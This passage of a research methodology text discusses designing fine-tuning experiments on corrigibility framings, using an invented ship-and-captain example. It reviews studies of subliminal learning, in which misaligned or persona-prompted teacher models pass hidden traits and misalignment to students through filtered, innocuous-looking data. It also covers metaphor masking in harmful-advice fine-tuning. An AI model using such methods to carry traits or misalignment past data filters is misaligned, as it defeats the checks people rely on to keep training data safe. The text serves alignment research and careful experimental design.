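If one model wrote the ship answers and another wrote the plain ones, having a third model rewrite both sets would make their styles somewhat more similar. The results above suggest that much of the original difference would remain. Summarising both sets would remove more of that difference, but it would also remove some of the advice and probably most of the metaphor.

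Rewriting only one set is worse, because it leaves the rewriting model's habits in that set alone (discussed in the earlier section on writing both versions from one source). The drop from 98.7% to 29.0% after style transfer shows how much a single rewrite can change the word patterns a classifier relies on.

Both sets also have to come from the same version of the same model. Sun and colleagues found that classifiers could distinguish any two of four sizes of Qwen2.5 with 63.1% to 85.5% accuracy. If a researcher regenerates the 50 worst neutral answers with a larger model because it follows length limits better, the neutral set picks up slight traits that the framed set lacks. The researcher can avoid this by regenerating both members of those 50 pairs with the larger model, and then has to rerun the audit on the new text.

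## Whether a model learns the style differences that remain

Suppose the audit shows that the ship answers have longer sentences than the plain ones. The classifiers in the previous section show that a program can detect such a difference. They don't show that a model fine-tuned on the ship answers will write longer sentences, or that the difference will change how often the model accepts corrections. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because a model can copy a habit without behaving differently in any way that matters, and can also pick up a change in behaviour from text without copying any visible habit.

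### Copying the style of the training data

Sun and colleagues tested copying in two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. Both were base models, which have learned to continue text but not yet to answer as an assistant. Accuracy at telling the two models' replies apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, so training on the same text made their replies much more alike.

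They then fine-tuned two copies of the base model Qwen2.5-7B, one on Llama's replies to a set of prompts and the other on Gemma's replies to the same prompts. A classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy, almost as well as it had separated Llama from Gemma (99.9%). The copies started out identical, so this is strong evidence that fine-tuned models reproduce what distinguishes their training texts.

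Some of that may be content, as with the paraphrased replies in the previous section. A chat model might also copy less than a base model, because it already has an assistant style of its own. The ship answers and the plain ones are also far more alike than Llama's replies and Gemma's. It is reasonable to expect the ship copy to write somewhat longer sentences, but how much longer can't be predicted from these experiments.

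### Opening words that set off reasoning

Showing that style changes behaviour is harder. Habibe and Jin (2025) report in *Accidental Misalignment* that linguistic and structural patterns in apparently benign fine-tuning sets correlate with the models' vulnerability to hostile prompts. But datasets that differ in language usually differ in topic and source too, and any of these could be responsible. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that style causes the vulnerability, though it is a good reason to test whether a style difference has an effect.

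Editing the training data while holding everything else fixed gives much better evidence. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) did this with Olmo-3-7B, a base model whose training data is public. On its own, the model solved 42% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics test. It solved 78% when the researchers started each answer with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". In data from a late stage of the model's training, "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts.

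They retrained the model on three versions of a 10-billion-token dataset to find out whether the word's effect came from the data. All three runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and used the same data order and random seed. The first run used the original data. The second used data with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout. The third used the data from the second run, but with "Okay," in place of the label "Question:" at the start of paragraphs in a collection of short questions and answers. The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems that each model solved.

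| Start of the answer | Original data | "Okay" renamed "chicken" | "Okay" also reused for questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to the model | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" supplied | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" supplied | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

All the scores are lower than those of the released model, which had ten times as much of this training. Renaming made "Chicken" about as effective as "Okay", although the word has nothing to do with mathematics. "Okay" kept its effect after it had disappeared from the data, probably because the model had learned the association in earlier training. It lost the effect only when it had a new use in the data. So deleting a phrase from both fine-tuning sets may not remove an association that the original model already has.

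The edits also raised the score when the researchers supplied no opening. The retrained models began more answers with a solution, but Wang and colleagues could not establish that this caused the improvement. They trained each version only once, and the published error ranges cover repeated answers from one model, not repeated training. The pattern recurred when they renamed "Alright" as "Duck", and again in a different model, SmolLM3-3B. With SmolLM3, they renamed fewer than 1,500 openings in 1.7 million documents, and the score after "Chicken" rose from 1.1% to 11.7%.

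Punctuation and line breaks mattered too. Olmo-3-7B gave harmful responses to harmful requests 42.4% of the time when its answer started with "Okay" and a comma, but 0.2% of the time when a full stop and a blank line came before "Okay".

Training can change behaviour largely by changing how answers begin. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the probability of Olmo's "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the trained model solved 75.1% of the problems. The base model solved 77.7% when it continued the trained model's openings, while the trained model solved only 43.7% when it continued the base model's openings.

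Fine-tuning on the ship answers might work in a similar way. Suppose many of them open with "At once" and few of the plain ones do. If the original model associates that phrase with compliance, a copy that learns to open with it may accept more corrections without having learned anything from the captain. The researcher can test this by giving both copies the same first few words of the answer on every test question. If the gap falls from 12 points to 3, most of it probably depends on how the answers begin. The ship answers may not have this effect, because the Olmo experiments retrained a base model on billions of tokens, while the ship set has fewer than 200,000.

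### Subliminal learning

Anyone who looks for an opening word can find it. Training text can also carry a trait that has no visible relation to the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning, and their experiments use a teacher model and a student model:

1. The researchers give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers.
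3. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tune the student on the remaining sequences, without the owl prompt.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that student models of the owl-loving teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Teachers that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned also passed on their misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

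In the original experiments, the student acquired the trait when it had started from the same model as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation, and a simplified version of it is short. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the shared starting point by a small change $\epsilon\Delta$. Let $J$ be the matrix of slopes that shows how the model's outputs on some unrelated text change with each parameter. On that text, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about $\epsilon J\Delta$. A student that takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference changes its parameters by about $\eta\epsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The part of this change that lies along the teacher's own change is proportional to

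$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta\epsilon J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\epsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0$$

The result is never negative, whatever the text is about, so imitating the teacher on numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher in general. A student with a different starting point has a different $J$, so the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers one small step and a teacher whose parameters have changed. It doesn't directly cover a teacher that only has a system prompt, although prompted teachers also pass on their traits.

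Later work shows that a shared starting model makes a large difference but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained students on number sequences from teachers that shared varying amounts of their training history. The models were 160-million-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of small open models. For each run, they measured how much the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal exceeded a control student's.

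| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The medians leave out the runs that failed to beat every control, so they overstate the typical transfer, especially in the lower rows. Larger models show a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B wrote a million number sequences under a prompt about loving cats. A Qwen student trained on these sequences named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few per cent, up from none before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a skill can also pass to a student. The teacher was very good at counting letters, and a student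 trained on its answers to unrelated instructions gained 16.8 percentage points at the task. A control student trained with the same seed on the original model's answers to the same instructions did not improve, nor did a student from a different family, Nemotron.

Tang and colleagues also looked for the part of the data that carried the preference. They counted how often each number appeared at the start of the teacher's replies, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in Olmo models. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers destroyed the effect. The results may differ because the earlier experiments used chat models. In a framing experiment, a scrambled control could therefore carry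 a trait from the model that wrote it in some cases and lose that trait in others.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that trains only an adapter, and its rank sets the adapter's size. In their experiments, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained every parameter. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt changed between training and testing, as with the prompt cues described earlier. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with an empty one.

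"Artifact" seems too strong, because Tang and colleagues found transfer in Pythia when they trained every parameter. The dependence on rank and prompt still matters in practice, because many researchers would use LoRA for a set of 890 examples, and failing to find subliminal transfer with one rank or prompt doesn't rule it out with another.

### When a persona writes the training text

Number sequences differ greatly from advice about customer records. In the closest published test to a framing experiment, Gisler and colleagues kept the meaning of ordinary sentences fixed and varied only the persona of the model that rewrote them. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each of 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals several times under a system prompt about loving a particular animal. For the control, it paraphrased the same sentences with no system prompt.

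A second model scored each paraphrase's faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded those that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed any that contained words related to the animal. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 paraphrases of each kind and asked them 50 questions about favourite animals, sampling 200 answers to each.

The copy trained on the dolphin-lover's paraphrases chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control copy did. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles, 2.6 for elephants, 2.1 for wolves and 3.6 for owls, though the increase for owls was not statistically significant. The preference transferred even when the sentences insulted the animal. Training on a dolphin-lover's paraphrases of sentences such as "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing" raised the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, whereas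 training on the unprompted model's paraphrases produced no significant difference from the original model's preference.

These results should be read with some caution. The confidence intervals account for variation between the 50 questions but not between training runs. No human checked the paraphrases systematically, and small differences in meaning may have got past the filters. The control model had no system prompt, and a persona unrelated to animals would have been a closer placebo. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) replicates the basic finding with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, which makes a fluke less likely.

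*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* lists paraphrasing among the changes that destroy the hidden signal, which seems to contradict this. The effect probably depends on which model does the paraphrasing and when. A model with a persona adds its own pattern as it rewrites, while altering a finished dataset can disturb the pattern already there. Having an unprompted model rewrite both sets might therefore weaken a persona's pattern in one of them, but relying on this would be unwise.

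Behaviour closer to that in the ship experiment can also pass through ordinary text. Askin and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B teachers misaligned, had them answer benign questions, and filtered out answers that looked misaligned. Students trained on the remaining answers gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time, against 6.7% for the original model. When the teachers answered mathematics problems instead, the rate was 25.6%. The set of benign questions had only 1,200 examples, close to the size of the ship set. The filter may have missed subtly bad advice, so the 57.6% probably includes some transfer through content, though this is less likely to explain the mathematics result. The figures also come from the best run in a search over learning rates, so they may overstate the usual effect.

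In a framing experiment, a researcher might produce the ship answers by telling a model "You are a loyal first mate who respects the captain", and the plain answers by giving it no persona. The framed copy may then accept more corrections because a deferential persona wrote its training text. It might have accepted more corrections even if the same persona had written plain answers about an office.

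### Choosing who writes the two sets

The model that writes both sets should therefore have no persona in its system prompt. The earlier framing instruction, "Express the advice through a ship and its captain", describes the text. That seems safer than giving the model a persona, but it could still make the model write more deferentially.

The researcher can test for this by separating the persona from the metaphor. They give the model the first-mate prompt but have it write the advice literally, with no mention of ships, then train a third copy on the answers. If that copy accepts 76% of corrections and the ordinary neutral copy accepts 70%, a persona can pass to a model through plain text in this setting. The researcher still needs to run the content check from the section on writing the two versions, because a model playing a loyal first mate may add advice to obey.

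Choosing a generator from a different family than the model being fine-tuned also helps. The cross-family results with numbers suggest that this would weaken subliminal transfer, although Gisler and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both cite cases where preferences transferred between families through natural language.

Repeating the experiment with a second generator, which must also write both sets, tests whether the result depends on the first generator's habits. If the gap is 12 points with the first generator and 10 with the second, a quirk of either model probably doesn't explain it. If the gap is 12 points with the first and 2 with the second, the first model's habits may have produced most of the effect, or the second model may have written weaker metaphors. Reading samples from both generators should help determine which explanation is right.

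Two generators can have many of the same habits. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier without Grok's replies, and it then attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT. Replicating a result with a second generator is therefore more convincing if a classifier can easily tell the two generators apart. Even then, a ship instruction could make both write deferentially, so a second generator doesn't replace the persona test.

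### Crossing style with framing

A new generator changes many habits at once. When the audit has found one particular difference, such as sentence length, the researcher can vary it separately from the metaphor. This takes four sets, and for the customer-records question they might begin as follows:

| | Long sentences | Short sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | "Stop the reorganisation and go back to the old categories, as a helmsman turns the wheel when the captain changes course." | "Stop the reorganisation. Go back to the old categories. A helmsman turns the wheel when the captain changes course." |
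| Plain | "Stop the reorganisation and go back to the old categories, as the operator's change of instructions requires." | "Stop the reorganisation. Go back to the old categories. The operator's change of instructions requires it." |

The same model should write all four sets, with a second slot in its instructions for sentence length. The original experiment compared only the ship answers with long sentences and the plain answers with short ones. Suppose the four fine-tuned copies accept corrections at these rates:

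| | Long sentences | Short sentences | Effect of long sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 82% | 77% | 5 points |
| Plain | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| Effect of the ship | 7 points | 7 points | |

The original 12-point gap then consists of 7 points from the ship metaphor and 5 from sentence length. But the two effects don't have to be additive. If the ship copy with short sentences had scored 71% and the plain copy with long sentences 70%, the original gap would still be 12 points, but the metaphor would add 12 points with long sentences and only 1 with short ones. We should then conclude that the metaphor works in long sentences, perhaps because moving the comparison into its own sentence weakens it.

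In symbols, let $Y_{SL}$ and $Y_{SS}$ be the acceptance rates for ship answers with long and short sentences, and $Y_{PL}$ and $Y_{PS}$ the rates for plain ones. The average effect of the ship, and the amount by which that effect depends on sentence length, are

$$\frac{(Y_{SL}-Y_{PL})+(Y_{SS}-Y_{PS})}{2},\qquad (Y_{SL}-Y_{PL})-(Y_{SS}-Y_{PS})$$

With 400 test questions per copy, the standard error is about 2.1 points for the average effect and 4.2 for its dependence on style, before counting variation between training runs. The design can estimate the average effect reasonably well but would detect only a large dependence on style.

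Crossing style with framing works only for differences that the researcher can describe to the generator. Each further style difference doubles the number of sets, so crossing more than one or two soon becomes impractical. Some styles also change the advice itself. "It might be best to stop" differs from "Stop" in tone but is also weaker advice, so crossing hedging with framing would partly test the strength of the recommendation.

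### Measuring style in the trained copies' answers

The researcher should run the audit again on what the fine-tuned copies write. The prompts should be unrelated to corrections, such as requests for a recipe or a letter to a landlord, because answers about corrections may mention captains and make the comparison trivial. The original model should answer the same prompts. If its sentences and the neutral copy's both average 15 words, but the ship copy's average 19, the ship copy has learned to write longer sentences.

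The four-set design also needs this measurement. If the copies trained on long sentences don't write longer sentences than the other copies, they may barely have learned the style. Finding no effect of sentence length on corrections would then be weak evidence about what happens when a model does learn it.

If a classifier could not tell the copies' answers apart, that would be evidence against copied style, but it would not rule out a trait that came from the generator. For example, a student model that picked up a preference for owls from number sequences can write an ordinary recipe, and the preference may appear only when it is asked about animals.

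## Comparing the conditions and attributing the effect

So far, the researcher in the running example has counted accepted corrections. Suppose the researcher also counts how often each copy hands a decision back to the operator during ordinary tasks where nobody has corrected it, to see how far the lesson spreads. The invented rates are 30% for the framed copy, 26% for a scrambled copy, 24% for a placebo copy trained with baking sentences and 18% for the neutral copy.

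### Splitting the gap

If $Y_F$, $Y_S$, $Y_P$ and $Y_N$ are the four rates, the raw gap between framed and neutral is the sum of three smaller gaps:

$$\underbrace{Y_F-Y_N}_{12}=\underbrace{(Y_P-Y_N)}_{6}+\underbrace{(Y_S-Y_P)}_{2}+\underbrace{(Y_F-Y_S)}_{4}$$

The first 6 points would come from adding any text, the next 2 from the ship vocabulary and the last 4 from the metaphor's meaning as a frame. A researcher who trained only the framed and neutral copies would report a 12-point effect, three times the 4 points that come from the frame.

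The equation is true by arithmetic for any four numbers. Treating its terms as the effects of three ingredients requires additivity, the assumption that each ingredient adds the same number of points regardless of which others are present. This assumption fails if the word "captain" has an effect only in sentences where somebody obeys a captain. The 4 points are then a joint effect of the vocabulary and the meaning, and no control can separate the two, because nobody can write the framing without its words.

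The split is also wrong if a control has an effect of its own. If disorder in the scrambled text lowers the rate by 3 points, a scramble without that effect would have scored 29%, and the correct split would be 5 points for vocabulary and 1 for meaning. Point differences are also harder to interpret when rates are near 0% or 100%. A step from 97% to 98% removes a third of the remaining failures, while a step from 50% to 51% removes a fiftieth, so equal point differences may not reflect equal changes in the model.

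Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, needed a similar assumption to run ten experiments inside a single training run. They call experiments independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution regardless of which others are present. To test this, they briefly trained a model on each experiment's data alone and then on all of it together, measuring every outcome each time. They found no significant dependence among their ten experiments. They did find dependence between benchmarks, where training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points.

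The cited study advises caution about assuming that effects add up when two experiments target similar behaviours. The ingredients of a framing all target the same behaviour, so this assumption is much less safe here than in that study. For length or sentence style, the researcher can test the assumption with the four-set design from the previous section. For vocabulary and meaning, it is more honest to report the 4 points as the effect of adding the meaning when the vocabulary is already there.

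### Reading the pattern of results

| Framed | Scrambled | Placebo | Neutral | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26% | 24% | 18% | Added text, vocabulary and meaning may all contribute |
| 30% | 18% | 18% | 18% | The meaning matters, if the scrambled copy learned the advice as well as the others did |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 18% | The vocabulary or general theme is enough to produce the effect |
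| 30% | 30% | 30% | 18% | Any added text has the effect, so the result says nothing about this framing |
| 30% | 10% | 24% | 18% | Scrambling probably did damage, so only the placebo is a usable control |
| 30% | 26% | 36% | 18% | The placebo is active, and the researcher needs others |
| 18% | 18% | 18% | 18% | The experiment detected no effect, though a small one may exist |

Several rows depend on two rates being equal, which is harder to establish than a difference. Finding no statistically significant difference between 30% and 29% isn't enough. The researcher should choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and claim equality only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it.

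Models with equal rates can also behave differently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for emergent misalignment covering eight models and thirteen training sets, finds that fine-tuned models with nearly identical overall misalignment rates can differ substantially in which harmful behaviours they show. Similarly, the framed and scrambled copies might both hand back 30% of decisions, but one might hand back the risky ones and the other the trivial ones.

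If the budget covers only three conditions, the best choice is usually framed, scrambled and neutral. The scrambled set contains added text, so framed minus scrambled still isolates the 4 points due to meaning. The researcher can no longer divide the other 8 points between added text and vocabulary, but that division rarely matters much. Dropping the neutral set would be worse, because the researcher couldn't tell whether a gap between framed and scrambled arose because the framing raised the rate or because the scramble lowered it.

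This advice assumes a fluent scramble, such as sentences in which the captain and helmsman appear but neither gives orders. If shuffled words are the only option, the placebo is a better third condition. The 6-point gap then combines the effects of vocabulary and meaning, but it is easier to interpret than a gap that includes the damage from disordered text.

### Why the training run is the unit of replication

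If a copy trained on the ship set answers 400 test questions, all the answers come from one trained model, so together they are only one observation of the effect of training on that set. Another copy trained on the same set with a different random seed (the number that fixes the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples) would have a different rate, and asking the first copy more questions can't show how large the difference would be. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the standard name, pseudoreplication, for the mistake of counting the answers as 400 observations of the training effect. It advises using the level at which conditions are independently re-rolled as the unit of analysis, which in this experiment is the training run.

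Scores can differ a lot between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, found no gain in accuracy, and built five more training sets to fix the problem. They then retrained one configuration, changing only the seed. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any single-run difference between datasets or recipes that they had been interpreting, and they had to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down.

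Safety scores also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned small models five times on identical data. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters complied with 73% of harmful requests after one run and 82% after another. Some of that spread came from randomness in how the models wrote their answers, which Fraser and colleagues measured separately by testing a single model five times. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), which examines models that learn from their own answers, changing the seed reversed one method's result. Out of the same 175 problems, the method gained 20 and lost 11 in the first run, but gained 19 and lost 29 in the second, and gained 18 and lost 24 in the third.

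Some settings are less noisy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five fine-tunes on different samples of documents from the same pool, each with the same number of tokens. Its authors concluded that single runs gave reasonable estimates in that setting, though they hadn't repeated their other runs. Noise also differs between measures of the same models. In the three Greek runs, the share of reasoning written in Greek stayed at its ceiling and typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words, while the share of answers that omitted the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. A researcher therefore has to measure the noise in the behaviour under study and can't rely on the noise measured in a benchmark score.

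### Estimating the noise between runs

As before, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation between training runs. With $r$ runs per condition, an average rate of $p$ and $q$ test questions, the standard error of the gap between two conditions is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{r}\left(\sigma_r^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{q}\right)}$$

If $\sigma_r$ is 3 points and $p$ is 24%, one run per condition with 400 questions gives a standard error of 5.2 points. Asking 40,000 questions instead lowers it only to 4.3. Training four copies per condition and asking each the original 400 questions lowers it to 2.6, with far fewer answers to grade.

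To estimate the noise, the researcher trains each of $C$ conditions $r$ times and pools the deviations of the runs from their own condition's average:

$$s^2=\frac{1}{C(r-1)}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{r}\left(Y_{cj}-\bar Y_c\right)^2$$

This estimate includes sampling noise from the test as well as training noise, so it covers the whole bracket in the previous formula. Pooling across conditions makes it much more precise. If three runs of one condition give a standard deviation of 3 points, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 1.6 to 18.9 points. If the same estimate comes from three runs of each of the four conditions, the interval is 2.0 to 5.7 points.

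The pooled figure assumes that every condition is about equally noisy and that the noise is roughly symmetric. Both assumptions can be wrong, as in the Greek runs, where two were nearly identical and one collapsed. Publishing the rate for every run, not only the average, lets readers see such a failure.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the usual formula for how many runs each condition needs. To detect a gap $\Delta$ at the 5% level with 90% probability, the number is about

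$$n\gtrsim 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. For a $\sigma$ of 3 points, the ship experiment needs the following:

| Gap to detect | Size | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Framed minus neutral | 12 points | 2 |
| Placebo minus neutral | 6 points | 6 |
| Framed minus scrambled | 4 points | 12 |
| Scrambled minus placebo | 2 points | 48 |

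Detecting that the ship set changes behaviour takes few runs, but attributing the change to the metaphor's meaning takes about six times as many. The formula is slightly optimistic for very small numbers of runs, but this doesn't change the overall pattern. Most published work uses fewer runs than attribution requires. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports averages over three seeds, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) plots three seeds for each model it fine-tuned on good or bad advice. Three seeds can reveal a wildly unstable result, but they are too few to divide a 12-point gap into its parts.

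A repeat should rerun every random step that differs between the conditions, as *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) argues. Generating the ship answers also involved randomness, so retraining on one fixed set measures only part of the noise. Ideally, some repeats should use newly generated versions of all four sets.

The analysis then has to keep the training runs separate. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the data many times with replacement, and here each redraw should sample training runs as well as questions. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of sensor records from homes, calculated the interval for one small improvement in two ways. Averaging five seeds and redrawing only households gave 0.0004 to 0.0075. Redrawing seeds too gave −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero, and the paper reported a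 null result.

### Masking the metaphors in harmful advice

In the study closest to the ship experiment, Hu and colleagues tested whether metaphors help harmful behaviour spread from one subject to another. They used Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a smaller one built on Llama. They fine-tuned the models on harmful but innocent-sounding medical, legal and security advice. In the main experiment, they trained Qwen on 19,000 harmful medical answers and tested it on security and legal questions, which those answers didn't cover.

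Hu and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B a definition and 36 examples to find the metaphors. The definition counts a word as metaphorical if its meaning in the passage contrasts with a more basic or physical meaning but is comparable to it, as in "attack an argument". Qwen3-32B found 49,772 metaphors, about 2.6 per answer. The researchers masked these in one copy of the data and an equal number of random tokens in another. They describe this as perturbing the data, which suggests that the masks hid the words from the model being fine-tuned rather than only excluding them from the loss.

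Masking adds no new wording, so it avoids the extra claims and changes of register that a literal paraphrase can introduce. But it also removes whatever else the word conveyed, so the comparison depends on how well the random masks match that loss of information.

A judge model rated each answer's harmfulness on five levels, and the table gives the share in the top two.

| Model | Test questions | Random masks | Metaphors masked | Difference |
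|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Security | 47.1% | 28.8% | 18.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Legal | 28.0% | 19.3% | 8.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 18.3% | 15.7% | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Security | 37.0% | 35.2% | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | TruthfulQA | 50.8% | 46.0% | 4.8 points |

All five differences have the same sign, but they count as only two replications, because the three Qwen rows come from one pair of trained models and the two DeepSeek rows from another. Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs, seeds or error bars.

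Each test has 400 questions, so sampling error alone can't explain Qwen's security or legal results. Variation between training runs could explain the security gap if its standard deviation were above about 6 points, and the legal gap if it were 2.3 points. The Greek runs had a standard deviation of 4.4 points on a different kind of test, and Dubiński and colleagues found much larger variation in one of their setups. The security result is therefore probably real, but the legal result could easily be noise.

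The DeepSeek differences are small enough to be sampling error. Hu and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that larger models are more sensitive to metaphors. But the models also come from different families, and in the poetry experiments described below, Qwen had ten epochs of harmful fine-tuning and DeepSeek had two. Any of these differences could explain the contrast.

### How good a control is random masking?

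A random mask hides the same number of tokens as the metaphor mask, but different kinds of tokens. Many tokens in ordinary prose are articles, prepositions, punctuation or pieces of longer words, which the model could often predict from the remaining text. The detector picks mostly verbs, nouns and adjectives. If the hidden metaphors have an average loss of 3 under the original model and the random tokens an average of 1, masking the metaphors removes three times as much training signal as masking the same number of random tokens.

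The masked words may also be what makes the text harmful. Hu and colleagues give "bypass" as an example of a metaphor that links medicine to security. In the invented sentence "You can bypass the prescription", masking "bypass" removes both the metaphor and the bad advice, while a random mask on "the" removes neither. The lower misalignment could then come from less harmful training data rather than from the loss of metaphors.

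The amount of masked text may not match between the two sets. Hu and colleagues say in one place that they masked the same number of tokens, and in another that they found 49,772 metaphors and masked an equal number of random tokens. The detector's examples include whole phrases, such as "attacked my argument" and "drove home the point", so one metaphor can span several tokens. If the second description is literal and the average metaphor has three tokens, they masked about 149,000 tokens in the metaphor set and about 50,000 in the control set.

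In their experiment on repairing a misaligned model, they trained misaligned Qwen models on a few good medical answers and measured how often the judge put the models' own answers in the worst category. After ten good examples, the rate was 25% with metaphors masked and 17% with random masks. After 100, it was 10% and 9%. Masking the metaphors therefore seems to weaken good lessons as well as bad ones. That fits the claim that metaphors help a lesson spread, but it fits equally well if the detector picks informative words and masking them weakens the effect of any training text.

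Evidence from inside the model somewhat favours metaphors as the explanation. Hu and colleagues identified internal features that became more active as the model became misaligned. With metaphors masked, the features linked to harm across subjects rose less than with random masks, but those linked only to medical harm rose more or barely changed. If the model had simply learned less, both kinds of feature would probably have risen less. This evidence comes from a single pair of runs and a handful of features, though. Asking both models medical questions would be a more direct test, but the study doesn't report the masked models' rates on such questions.

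### Errors by the detector and the judge

On VUA20, a set of texts in which experts have labelled the metaphors, 49% of what the detector flagged was metaphorical (its precision), and it found 45% of the metaphors (its recall). If those rates held for the medical answers, about 24,400 of the 49,772 masks covered real metaphors, and another 29,800 metaphors stayed in the data. The set described as "metaphors masked" would then still contain more than half of its metaphors.

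Hu and colleagues argue that the missed metaphors make their estimate conservative. That is true of the misses alone, but the false alarms are a bigger problem. They say that high precision matters because masking non-metaphorical content introduces confounds, but their detector's 49% precision is high only compared with the 26% to 29% of the others they tried. About 25,000 masks may have covered literal words that a language model flagged for some other reason, and the random control doesn't select words in that way.

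The judge is less of a concern. The appendix compares its ratings with human ones for 100 answers from each condition:

| Sample | Seriously harmful, according to the judge | According to human annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Random masks | 54% | 66% |
| Metaphors masked | 42% | 37% |
| Difference | 12 points | 29 points |

Hu and colleagues discuss only the judge's false alarms, which were more common with metaphors masked. The judge also missed 13 serious answers in the random-mask sample but only 2 in the metaphor-mask sample. Both kinds of error make the gap between the conditions look smaller, so correcting them would strengthen the result, but only if the annotators didn't know which condition each answer came from. The samples also aren't typical, since the judge rated 42% of the metaphor-mask sample as serious, compared with 28.8% and 19.3% in the full security and legal tests.

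### Was there an unmasked model?

Without a model trained on the unmasked answers, the 18.3-point gap could mean that masking metaphors reduced misalignment or that random masking increased it. In the test of longer training mentioned in the first section, misalignment on security questions was 24.5% after ten epochs and 47.1% after twenty. The first figure is the same as the result for the baseline in the poetry experiment, and the second is the same as the result for random masks. This leaves several possibilities:

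- An unmasked model trained for twenty epochs happened to score exactly what the random-mask model did. Random masks then did no harm, and masking metaphors lowered misalignment by 18.3 points.
- The twenty-epoch figure is the random-mask result, reused. The study then gives no unmasked rate to compare with the masked ones.
- The masked models trained for ten epochs, as the table of masking results implies when it says that other settings matched the poetry experiment. The unmasked rate would then be about 24.5%, and both kinds of masking would have raised misalignment, random masks by about 23 points and metaphor masks by about 4.

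The last possibility would reverse the interpretation, because masking metaphors would then not have reduced misalignment at all. This probably didn't happen, since there is no obvious reason for random masks to double the rate. The published figures don't rule it out, but the paper could do so by stating the number of epochs for each model in a single line.

### The poetry experiment

Hu and colleagues also tried adding metaphors by training Qwen3-32B on 42,700 poems unrelated to medicine before fine-tuning it on the harmful medical answers for ten epochs. Serious misalignment rose from 24.5% to 53.8% on security questions and from 23.8% to 60.4% on legal ones. These effects are the largest in the study, but also the hardest to attribute to the metaphors, because the baseline model had no extra pretraining.

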